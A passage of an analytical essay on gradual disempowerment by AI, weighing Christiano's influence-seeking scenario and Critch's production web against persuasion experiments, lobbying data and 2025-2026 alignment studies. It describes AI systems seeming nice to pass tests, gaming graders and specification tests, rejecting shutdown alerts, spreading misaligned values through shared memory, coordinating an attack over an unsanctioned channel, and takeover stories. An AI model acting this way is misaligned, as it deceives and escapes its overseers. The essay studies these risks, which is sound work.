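| 43 of the same debaters, later | 8 more hours, with coaching | 9.7 |
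| Leading AI models | an instruction to supply information | about 12.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement was still too small to distinguish from chance. In the first two experiments, no individual's estimated persuasive effect exceeded the AI average.

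A fourth experiment measured how much people donated. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The reason for the AI's advantage matters more to Christiano's claim than the size of the advantage. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The debaters seem to have lost because the AI could write more in the time, and there was no sign that it had a hidden way of influencing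 people. The researchers restricted speed and length together, so the design cannot separate their effects. The chat rules may also have held the debaters back, since they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of checkable claims explains much of the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the groups that made more claims persuaded people more. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters in the same study made fewer than five claims per conversation and were as persuasive as the restricted AI.

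More troublingly, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learnt a lot. These findings come closest to testing Christiano's claim about reasoning, because they concern people's ability to tell good information from bad and not just where their opinions end up. This weakness is probably old, but someone who can check two or three claims in a conversation is much worse placed against a persuader who makes 37.

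### Fading effects and better beliefs

These changes of mind fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A follow-up survey in September 2026 covered 2,782 participants from the contest with experts, five to ten months after their original conversations. AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Unlike the main experiments, the follow-up was not preregistered.

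It matters less that a persuasive effect fades if people act on it first. A voter needs to hold a new opinion only until polling day, and society may live with the result for years. A persuader can also try again, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. This may be the most important missing result for gradual disempowerment, since people now talk to AI systems week after week.

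The same persuasive ability can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that dialogues with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories over a two-month follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues found in 2026 that conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. However, Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

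If AI can argue people both into and out of the same kind of belief, the result depends heavily on who instructs it. But the two may not be equally easy. If people reason fairly well, true conclusions should be easier to argue for than false ones when the persuader puts equal effort into both, and over many conversations that advantage would favour true beliefs. Measuring this advantage as models improve would test Christiano's claim better than measuring the average shift in opinion.

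### Judgement in everyday use

People can also lose their judgement without anyone trying to persuade them. Besides the rated conversations, *Who's in Charge?* used Claude to classify 1.5 million ordinary ones from a week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In these conversations, the assistant often confirmed what users already suspected, for example that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and users returned with larger claims for it to confirm. It seldom invented facts. Other users asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and rarely disputed the assistant's answer.

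Moderate or severe cases were concentrated in personal matters. They made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on society and culture, but less than 1 per cent of those on software, by far the most common subject. Evidence of actual harm was much rarer. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets sending a message that the assistant wrote may never return to say so.

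These figures are rough. The researchers report that Claude's classifications agreed with human ones more than 95 per cent of the time, but they counted a one-step difference on a four-step scale as agreement. The study covers only one company's product and examines each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether anyone's judgement declined over months of use. Among conversations that users rated, worrying cases became more common during 2025. That could reflect a change in the assistant, in its users, or in which users leave ratings.

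The users in these conversations mostly asked the AI to make decisions for them, unlike the people in Christiano's Part I, whose reasoning loses a contest with machines. Society could lose human judgement this way too, and the loss would be harder to blame on manipulation. In many cases it may not be a loss, since people have always deferred to doctors and lawyers, and some skills are no longer worth keeping.

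### From one conversation to a society

In each persuasion experiment, paid volunteers gave a stranger or a machine their attention for several minutes. Outside a study, a persuader has to reach people first and then keep them interested. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people's exposure to different messages varies far more than the messages' persuasiveness, so reach may matter more than skill. It may also be harder for a machine to be more persuasive than someone's friends and family than to be more persuasive than a stranger.

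But scale can make small rates important. At the rate found in Claude's conversations, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion daily. Some decisions also depend on a few people and hardly at all on mass opinion. A system that could win over the handful of auditors who check it would do more to bring about Part I than one that moved a million voters by two points.

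Someone who hears 37 claims, most of them true, and changes their mind may be reasoning perfectly well. None of these experiments tested whether people reasoned worse afterwards. Christiano's argument does not require that they did, because he claims that other forces become stronger relative to human reasoning. The contest with the debaters supports that claim, at least in text. But people use discussion to work out what they want as well as to persuade each other, and a score for agreement with a policy does not measure how well they work that out.

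If Alice and her opponent had equally good systems, their efforts to persuade Bob might cancel out and leave his vote unchanged. The experiments with real voters presented only one side in each conversation, so they cannot show how often this would happen. Even if Bob's vote didn't change, two conversations of the most persuasive kind would still give him about 13 false claims, some from each side, and he would have no good way to identify them. Competition also doesn't reliably keep persuaders honest. In the simulations by El and Zou, training to win over an audience made messages less honest more often than it made them more honest.

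For opposing persuasion to cancel out, someone also has to argue the other side. On a question such as how fast to automate, the organisations with the best AI systems may all want the same answer. Rivals may also depend on the same few developers for their systems. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could then favour one side by deciding which positions its models will generate arguments for, even if every campaign had equal access to them.

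## Influence-seeking systems and what they use communication for

The persuasion experiments measured what AI systems can do when somebody instructs or trains them to persuade. Part II of *What failure looks like* is about influence-seeking systems, which might use the same ability for a purpose nobody gave them. Christiano uses "influence" to mean much more than sway over opinion, with control of an army as a central example. He later conceded that the word may mislead readers.

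### How training could produce them

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that turns a system's inputs into its actions. Training searches through many policies and keeps those that score well. Suppose one of them seeks influence and models the world well enough to plan. If it scores badly, the developer changes or discards it, and it gets no influence. Its best plan is therefore to do the task well, so the developer cannot use the score to tell it apart from a policy that simply does what the developer intended.

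This can happen even if the developer chose a goal that penalises grabbing power. The trained system may end up pursuing a different goal from the one the score rewards, and Christiano worries mostly about that difference.

Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. Influence helps with many different goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target, so a blind search would find influence-seeking policies more often. Training instead modifies policies that already work, and it may find one that does roughly the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. This is less reassuring later on, because if a capable system still has a slightly wrong idea of its task, making it a little more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as correcting the idea would. Christiano thought it very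 plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

He compares influence-seekers to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, which tend to expand once they exist. *The selfish machine* objects to a similar comparison by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who fears that market competition will breed selfish and deceptive AI. The essay accepts that markets weed out unsuccessful systems, but argues that selection need not produce selfishness, because cases of selection differ in such things as how faithfully things are copied and how abruptly a small change alters their success. This counts against the prediction that influence-seekers will spread once they exist. It matters less to the argument about training, which requires only that two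 sorts of policy get the same score.

### Selecting for systems that seem nice

Christiano argues that if a developer who suspects the problem tests systems and gives more responsibility to those that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. He adds that careless testing can make matters worse.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose 1 candidate system in 100 is influence-seeking. Well-meaning systems pass each test with probability $h$, which is below 1 because they are sometimes clumsy, and influence-seekers pass with probability $s$. If the tests are independent and the developer keeps only the systems that pass all $n$ of them, then among the survivors

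$$\frac{\text{influence-seekers}}{\text{well-meaning systems}} = \frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{s}{h}\right)^n.$$

Suppose influence-seekers pass each test with probability $s = 0.99$, because they take particular care over tests, and other systems pass with probability $h = 0.90$. Fifty tests then raise the influence-seekers' share from 1 per cent to about 54 per cent. If the tests are slightly more thorough, so that $s$ is 0.80 and $h$ is unchanged, fifty tests reduce that share from 1 per cent to about 1 in 36,000.

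Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seekers "immune systems". He assumes they work only while the suppressor has an epistemic advantage, which means knowing or working out things that the influence-seeker cannot conceal. In the calculation, this advantage brings $s$ below $h$. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the immune system too. If they do so largely with machine learning, the immune system may itself become influence-seeking.

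### Advice, happiness and trust

Early in the scenario Part II describes, influence-seeking systems make reasonable-looking policy recommendations so that people will consult them more widely, and they try to help people feel happy. Much later, manipulation and deception are one way the bloodless revolution could happen.

The early advice may be good, because people consult an adviser more when its recommendations work. Someone who checked every statement might find nothing false. The system conceals only its reason for giving the advice, and it may never have to lie about that because nobody asks.

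Part I can leave the public just as manipulated, but for a different reason. If Bob's AI adviser misleads him because its developer trained it to win votes for Alice, training it on a better measure of Bob's interests would help. An influence-seeking adviser might instead serve Bob well for years, until he relied on it for his savings, medical care and vote. It would do as well on the better measure as on the old one, so the developer would have to find out what drives the system, or Bob would have to depend on it less.

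It may be hard to tell from the outside which adviser Bob has. Christiano sees no clear boundary between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that is no longer pursuing the proxy.

### Whose knowledge the immune system needs

The immune-system premise is mainly about overseers: the developers, auditors and perhaps regulators who can retrain or withdraw a system. They need to know how the system would behave if it could gain by misbehaving. A free press cannot publish this if nobody knows it, and open debate will not reveal it when the millions of people taking part have had good experiences with the system.

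The public matters less directly, because suppressing influence-seeking systems requires sacrifices that people must be willing to make. Christiano expects people to understand the danger in general terms but struggle to say how large it is. They may therefore put off those sacrifices until there is a clear warning shot, perhaps an automated company that disappears with the money. If overseers are good at stopping small failures, there may be no medium-sized failure to learn from. Honest news outlets would help people interpret a warning shot correctly, while captured outlets could explain it away.

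### Whether trained models seek influence

Research from 2025 and 2026 has found many systems that pursue good scores and few signs of systems that pursue lasting influence. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer and looked for attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task required. Across 2,800 tasks, an AI judge flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. Corrected rates ranged from zero to 5.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate because it often began tasks that nobody had assigned yet, which the researchers attributed partly to hallucination. No other model exceeded 1.6 per cent. Threatening to terminate models that performed poorly did not clearly raise the average rate.

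During some runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the alerts because it took them for attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. The researchers did not count these refusals as power-seeking, so the figures above exclude them. Suspicion of forged messages may be a good habit, but it is a serious problem when an overseer needs to stop the system.

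The tasks were short, and none of them tested persuasion. Part II also predicts low rates from any influence-seeker that can recognise a test, so the results are reassuring only if the models could not have hidden their aims. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, supports that assumption in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), where it judged current systems poor at stealth and long-term planning.

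Researchers can get round the problem by changing what a model believes about its grader (the person or program that scores its work) and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learnt that the grader rewarded a certain style of code while another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite. The other copy learnt the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies used the style showed how far the model followed the grader's preference over the other authority's. As a check, they applied the method to a model that others had trained to cheat for reward, and the difference on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

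They then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The later versions tended to side with the grader more. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could not finish the task without it. The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

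This supports Christiano's claim that training can teach a system to give its examiners whatever they reward, but it does not show why the system does so. A model may value approval for its own sake or use it to gain influence later, and Højmark and colleagues note that their definition does not distinguish between these motives.

Other findings fit Part I better. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built tasks on which models could score highly by doing something unintended. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most of eight settings. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, criticises AI assistants for doing sloppy work and overselling it. Overselling misleads the person who has to check the work, but it can be explained without a long-term plan.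 Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from May 2026, describes current misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly centred on doing well in training and evaluations. It presents this as safer in many ways than a hidden long-term agenda, but still a possible route to human disempowerment.

In staged tests, models under pressure have also hidden capabilities and resisted correction. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, cautions that these results are not evidence that released models are malicious. The evidence is therefore better for the cause in Part I than for the one in Part II, although an influence-seeking system would also pursue good scores early on.

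### When the channel runs between AI systems

Influence-seeking might also emerge after training and spread from one AI system to another, as Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* described in May 2025. ("Memetic" spread is the spread of ideas by copying.) A company may run many copies of a model at once and give them a memory that persists between tasks. If one copy came to hold long-term influence-seeking values, it would have a reason to leave notes that led later copies to share them, while a copy that cared only about its current task would not.

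The notes would be cultural variants that no human would ever need to read. A rare disposition could become common in a model that passed every test before release, because testers may be unable to reproduce the long chain of memories that builds up in use. Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. It suggested keeping the memory in readable text, resetting it periodically, and using a copy of the model that can't access the memory to monitor the other copies.

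One critic replied that the notes would compete, and that notes bringing quick results would be copied more often than notes serving a long-term plan. The critic therefore expected sloppiness and cheating to spread before any drive for power. The answer was that a deployed system's work carries over from one task to the next, which makes long-term aims more natural than they are in training. By 2026 Redwood Research considered spread during deployment the most plausible near-term route to consistently hostile AI, though still quite unlikely at the time. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that leading models sometimes continue misconduct when they take over a task where it has already begun. The models may only be continuing the role they inherited, which would not require long-term values.

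AI systems have already communicated through channels that nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. They used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had used such boards in training since May.

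The agents were apparently trying to do well on a cybersecurity test, so the attack is better evidence of coordination than of a search for lasting influence. Still, it weakens the assumption that current systems cannot sustain a plan. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had already urged companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents.

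Coordination also matters for the violent ending in Part II. One reader of Christiano's essay objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would police one another. Another answered that many actors can defect at about the same time without a firm agreement, as Chinese military commanders did when they became warlords. Communication between AI systems would make both joint defection and mutual policing easier.

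### Part II without its claim about communication

If every public channel were accurate and open, the scenario in Part II would change very little. Influence-seeking systems would still gain their positions by being useful, and armies and ministries would still automate. Free discussion of the danger would add little, because Christiano already assumes that people broadly understand it. A revolution by manipulation would no longer be possible, but one could still happen by legal means, or leaders could give an order and find that nothing happens.

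The argument fails if overseers also have accurate knowledge of the systems' aims, because developers could then identify influence-seekers and refuse to deploy them. The outcome would depend on public channels only in particular cases, for example if a developer discovered the problem and kept quiet to protect its sales.

Keeping culture as responsive to people as it is today makes little difference either, because the systems' power comes from the work people have handed over to them, whatever people feel about it. Christiano does expect many people to sympathise with AI systems in a conflict, and a change in culture could increase the number who do.

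Unlike Part I, Part II also gives a reason why people would never regain their influence. After the catastrophe, or the quiet revolution, the systems that hold power are sophisticated enough that people probably cannot remove them. But this argument needs a stronger assumption about what training produces, and so far there is little direct evidence for it.

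## News, public relations and lobbying in the production web

Critch's production web requires only that companies try to produce more than their rivals, whereas Christiano's quiet revolution requires AI systems that seek influence. The story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

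The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Together they come to supply materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing that can build almost anything. One company develops software that does engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the staff at most of these companies, completing the production web.

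People benefit at first, because the companies sell huge quantities of goods at very low prices and pay off their former workers generously. But training has given the software some version of the goal of maximising production, and the companies have less and less reason to please anyone. Eventually they use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

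### Why it hardly matters who goes first

Critch uses the story to illustrate a robust agent-agnostic process, a tendency that persists no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic, since different people can lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

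In the production web, competition pushes companies to replace people with software. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and must either copy its rival or shrink. It makes no difference whether software replaces managers or engineers first, as long as it eventually replaces both. Shutting down or correcting a single company therefore achieves little, because another takes its place. Critch wants AI systems to have strong preferences against pushing people aside, but he also wants society to reduce the competitive pressure.

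Critch and Russell use the "flash crash" of 2010 to show that automated systems can cause damage for which nobody in particular is responsible. Trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People managed to reverse the crash afterwards, but in the production web story they lose the ability to reverse the harm.

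One reader who greatly admired the 2021 essay still found an assumption in it unconvincing. Critch supposes that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, whereas large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automated ones. Delay alone doesn't defeat the argument, since the slow versions of the story have no deadline. A lasting preference for businesses that people run would do more damage to it, because competition would then reward the companies that kept their staff. (Whether the companies would behave like this if their AI systems faithfully served their owners is a separate dispute.)

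### What stops people from stopping it

The four versions of 2021 and the retelling of 2023 differ most in what prevents people from resisting.

| Version | What is different | What blocks resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Software replaces managers first | Cheap goods, transactions that leave no paper trail, and competition law that looks for harm to consumers |
| 1b | Software replaces engineers first | The same as in 1a |
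| 1c | Banks automate, and governments demand detailed reports | Rivalry between countries, and the cost of a shutdown |
| 1d | Automated organisations trade and build from the start, within about two years | Favourable news, free houses and other gifts, and threats to some leaders |
| 2023 | The management software also brings good publicity | Unreadable records, dependence on the companies, and disagreement about when and how to act |

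No company controls the news in versions 1a to 1c. In 1a, regulators cannot work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply, because the companies have stopped using ordinary banks and an audit reveals very little. The courts do not help either, because they follow the consumer welfare standard, a test in competition law of whether a company's conduct harms its customers, and these customers are getting very good deals.

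Governments have more oversight in version 1c, where they make the companies and their banks report regularly on what they spend, how the spending serves their business and how the business will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract production-web companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen theirs too or fall behind. Some people ask officials to shut the web down and return to a human-centred economy, but the officials find no way to do this without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

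Critch's variants also serve as the removal test, because the three without any control of the news still end in extinction. But an author can give a story any ending, so the variants don't establish whether the other obstacles are strong enough on their own.

Versions 1a and 1b of the production web story could probably happen without anyone lying to the public, if one grants that nobody can understand the companies. For years there is no harm to report, and a newspaper could print a board member's worries but not confirm them. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, it is too late to act.

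Version 1c is more demanding, because some people recognise the danger and say so. Its outcome depends on governments failing to agree. If the largest economies could settle on common rules and enforce them, that outcome wouldn't follow, however good or bad the press was. Without such an agreement, each government might loosen its rules for fear of what other countries would do, even if its public was well informed.

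### What the anonymous news sites add

Version 1d begins when a fictional company launches a digital currency and gives away automated bargaining software to encourage people to use the currency. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which look for business opportunities online and negotiate by email without human managers. By day 90, many DAOs can predict the behaviour of human institutions very reliably and work out private information.

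One DAO then sets up anonymous news sites that leak true information about existing companies. The DAO chooses what to leak to alter the companies' bargaining positions and make them more willing to do business with DAOs. By day 150, DAOs have deals with almost every major company, and other DAOs are setting up their own news sites.

The sites' audience grows from executives to nearly everyone. People around the world read articles that DAOs have selected to make the new economy look good, and they generally feel that humanity has "won the lottery". Robots are also providing real benefits by building thousands of free houses. House prices fall, so DAOs give many homeowners cars, yachts or new houses to deter them from pressing for regulation. Some religious leaders call the changes a miracle. Worried officials respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because the DAOs seem to be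 doing good.

The news sites therefore help the DAOs win business and delay opposition. Delay matters more in 1d than in the slow versions, where people become dependent over years and nobody needs to keep them quiet in the meantime. In 1d the DAOs have only months to turn their first building contracts into large, well-defended facilities, and governments could still stop them during that period.

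But the gifts also discourage governments from acting. If honest newspapers replaced the anonymous sites, people would still have their free houses, and politicians would still hesitate to take them away. Some governments might act sooner, especially if reporters revealed that a single kind of organisation was behind so many deals. That could stop the process early, so the news sites may well affect whether 1d happens at all. But the sites don't build the factories, make people depend on them, or help exhaust the water and farmland.

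A ban on false statements would not have prevented the leaks. Readers don't know who is publishing the information, why it has appeared that week or what the publisher has held back. A channel is open as well as accurate only if readers know at least who is publishing.

By the second year, communication hardly matters. Armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. Factories begin to build other factories, each producing five more a day until its resources run out. At that rate, one factory would lead to nearly ten million after ten days, even if every factory closed after a single day. People could not organise a response through public debate in that time. Version 1d gives the news a larger role than any other version of the production web, but it is also the least gradual, and its threats and speed put it outside gradual disempowerment.

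### Good publicity, oil and cigarettes

In the 2023 version, the software recommends decisions that are more profitable and "also yield positive PR and networking opportunities for managers". This gives managers a personal reason to adopt the software that later replaces them. The companies also have different goals in this version, a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status that the software has learnt by imitating human business leaders.

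Because status depends on what others think, a system that pursued it might try to improve a company's reputation even where no sale or law was at stake. Critch and Russell don't develop the idea, and their story contains no campaign to win over the public. Instead, the world changes too gradually for people to agree on when to act. Even in their best case, a shutdown brings decades of economic dislocation, hardship and possibly famine.

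They compare the future AI industry to the oil industry, which people built but now find very hard to close or even regulate. They attribute this to oil companies interfering with their regulators, and say the same was true of tobacco "for many years". They cite earlier research on regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials who are supposed to control it. They also describe ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else and end up guarding the trees.

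Tobacco companies fought off regulation for decades, but people can manage without cigarettes, and many governments now tax them heavily and restrict their advertising. Oil companies have had the same kind of influence over governments, but their customers can't easily do without oil, which they need to get to work and heat their homes. This suggests that lobbying mostly delays regulation, and that the loss of control becomes permanent only if people grow dependent during the delay, as they do in the production web.

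Critch and Russell's clearest account of damaged communication is in a different story, "The Corrupt Mediator". In it, governments negotiate laws and treaties with the help of software that has learnt to maximise its own use. The software quickly settles the small disputes that trouble officials, but makes agreements between their governments so complicated that the governments cannot do without it. Over many years, trade declines and wars become more frequent. If governments used such software to negotiate common rules for a production web, they might fail to agree even if nobody had lobbied them.

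### People who lobby for AI companies

In the United States, people in the AI industry already spend heavily to influence who writes the rules. One channel for this money is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums but cannot give them directly to candidates. According to The Next Web (2026), the industry wants a single national framework that overrides state laws, and it wants to defeat legislators who push for tougher rules.

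The group raised $50.1 million in 2025, according to the federal filings that Axios cites in *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). In its own announcements, it gives a figure of $125 million, but that includes affiliated committees and nonprofit groups, according to NOTUS (2026). One linked nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Known donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

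AI industry money also supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs such candidates, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Later that year, Scripps News put the group's total at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

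The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. After the November elections, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future, with two races still undecided, and for 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. These proportions are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

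Winning candidates also do not always support the policies their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who publicly supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general-election races.

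Meanwhile, the public grew more hostile to AI. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. This opposition is the counteracting feedback that Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios. It contrasts with the grateful public of version 1d, but these voters had not been offered free houses. People who have benefited greatly from automation may be much harder to mobilise against it.

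However, an industry can block regulation without being popular. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress and escape a presidential veto, so opponents need to stop it at only one point. As Leading the Future's spokesman said after the election, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Anyone who can count on 41 senators can therefore block a law that most voters want. The anonymous news sites in 1d win over almost everyone, which may be far more people than the DAOs needed to persuade.

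### When software does the lobbying

People were running disguised news sites before they had AI systems to write them. In *Mystery Ohio news site boosting Ramaswamy's Amy Acton ad tied to California GOP non-profit* (2026), the Los Angeles Times investigated the Buckeye Bulletin, which presents itself as an Ohio news platform but names no staff or funders. It regularly publishes articles favouring the Republican candidate for governor. A nonprofit with ties to a Californian donor organisation manages its social media accounts. A researcher had linked the same nonprofit to seven similar outlets in 2024, when the group spent a little over $63,000 on advertisements that appeared up to 18 million times. That is about $3.50 per thousand appearances, but these figures don't show how many people read or believed the advertisements.

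The closest thing so far to a DAO's news site is The Wire by Acutus, which appeared at the end of December 2025. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* describes an investigation of the site by Model Republic, a publication of the watchdog group The Midas Project. A detection program judged 97 per cent of the site's articles to be partly or wholly AI-written, and the site's code referred to an "AI interviewer". Editorial review took a median of 44 seconds, and a person carried out only one of its five steps. Many of the articles defended the AI industry or attacked its critics.

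The site also gathered material from people who may not have known what was contacting them. A "Michael Chen" emailed an executive at the advocacy group Encode, asking for written answers for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. The investigators could not find any such reporter.

It is much less certain who is behind the site. The head of a public relations firm repeatedly promoted its articles, and his firm works for a company whose chief executive co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. From this the investigators inferred that the super PAC might be using the site. Landymore calls the connections circumstantial, and OpenAI had not answered questions when the article appeared. The site also seems to reach very few people, since only four posts on X linked to it, two of them by the same public relations man. The site shows that software can do most of the work of an anonymous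 political newspaper, but it has too few readers to do what the DAOs' sites do.

Chatbots can also send readers to disguised sites by citing them. Shortly before the November elections, reporters asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. It put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, as NPR reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026). The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It belonged to a group of 37 sites, ten of which each promoted a single Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. Nobody has established who runs the sites, and the Democrats' House campaign committee denied any involvement.

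A site like this needs hardly any human visitors if a chatbot passes on its claims, and the chatbot's owner doesn't have to support the candidate. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns, described a "competition for curation" in which campaigns try to get their material into AI answers and AI companies try to avoid being fooled. In 1d the DAOs had to publish the news and attract readers themselves, whereas an outsider with a few web pages could reach a chatbot company's users, at least until the company noticed.

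Companies in a production web could also use automated writing to influence officials more directly, without persuading voters. Letters to a legislator and comments on a proposed rule have been informative partly because each one took somebody time to write. If one person can produce a thousand different letters in an afternoon, officials learn less from the number they receive, and they may stop reading letters from people who wrote their own.

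### AI systems that argue for themselves

In all these cases people seem to have chosen the cause, even where software wrote the articles. The super PACs' money comes from people and companies with ordinary political and commercial interests. None of the news sites is an example of an AI system lobbying for its own ends, as a DAO does in 1d when it publishes news to serve goals that nobody gave it. A law that makes publishers disclose their funders could expose the people behind a disguised newspaper, but a DAO's newspaper might have no human beneficiary to expose.

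*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a later story in which AI systems have more open political interests. Language models first take over business correspondence, and by 2027 humanoid robots are common. People befriend the robots because they are patient and good at keeping secrets. When people begin to debate whether robots deserve moral rights, many robots argue fervently that they do, because somebody has trained or asked them to argue this. Some countries grant them rights. AI systems also prove better than people at discussing policy with voters, winning debates and avoiding scandal. They first advise politicians who promise to follow their advice, and in some countries they later hold office themselves.

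Robots eventually outnumber people as consumers and as voters. When covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it, the humans protest, but they have neither the money nor the votes to prevent it. Persuasion matters far more here than in versions 1a to 1c, because it wins the robots their legal standing. The robots persuade people openly, with arguments that many neuroscientists and animal rights campaigners in the story find reasonable. Accurate and open channels would therefore not obviously prevent this outcome, but a culture that kept today's view of machines might, because robots would remain property and could not vote.

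Critch had already given human attitudes a larger part in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He estimates a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, on top of a 35 per cent chance of extinction from an earlier loss of control. He now thinks that some people will knowingly let the gradual version happen, an attitude he calls "successionism", the acceptance of machines as humanity's successors. He expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate the process while it makes them more powerful. He has only thin evidence for this, a guess from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that between 1 and 10 per cent of AI developers are comfortable with human extinction.

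If he is right, a small minority can do the damage without persuading anyone else. A commenter was more hopeful, arguing that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the difficulty is getting them to agree that it is coming and on what would prevent it. AI could help with both, and a gradual process would leave years to use it. On this view accurate communication could save people, whereas in version 1c they see the danger and still cannot act. The disagreement is about whether those who object would still control enough of the economy and the state by the time they agreed.

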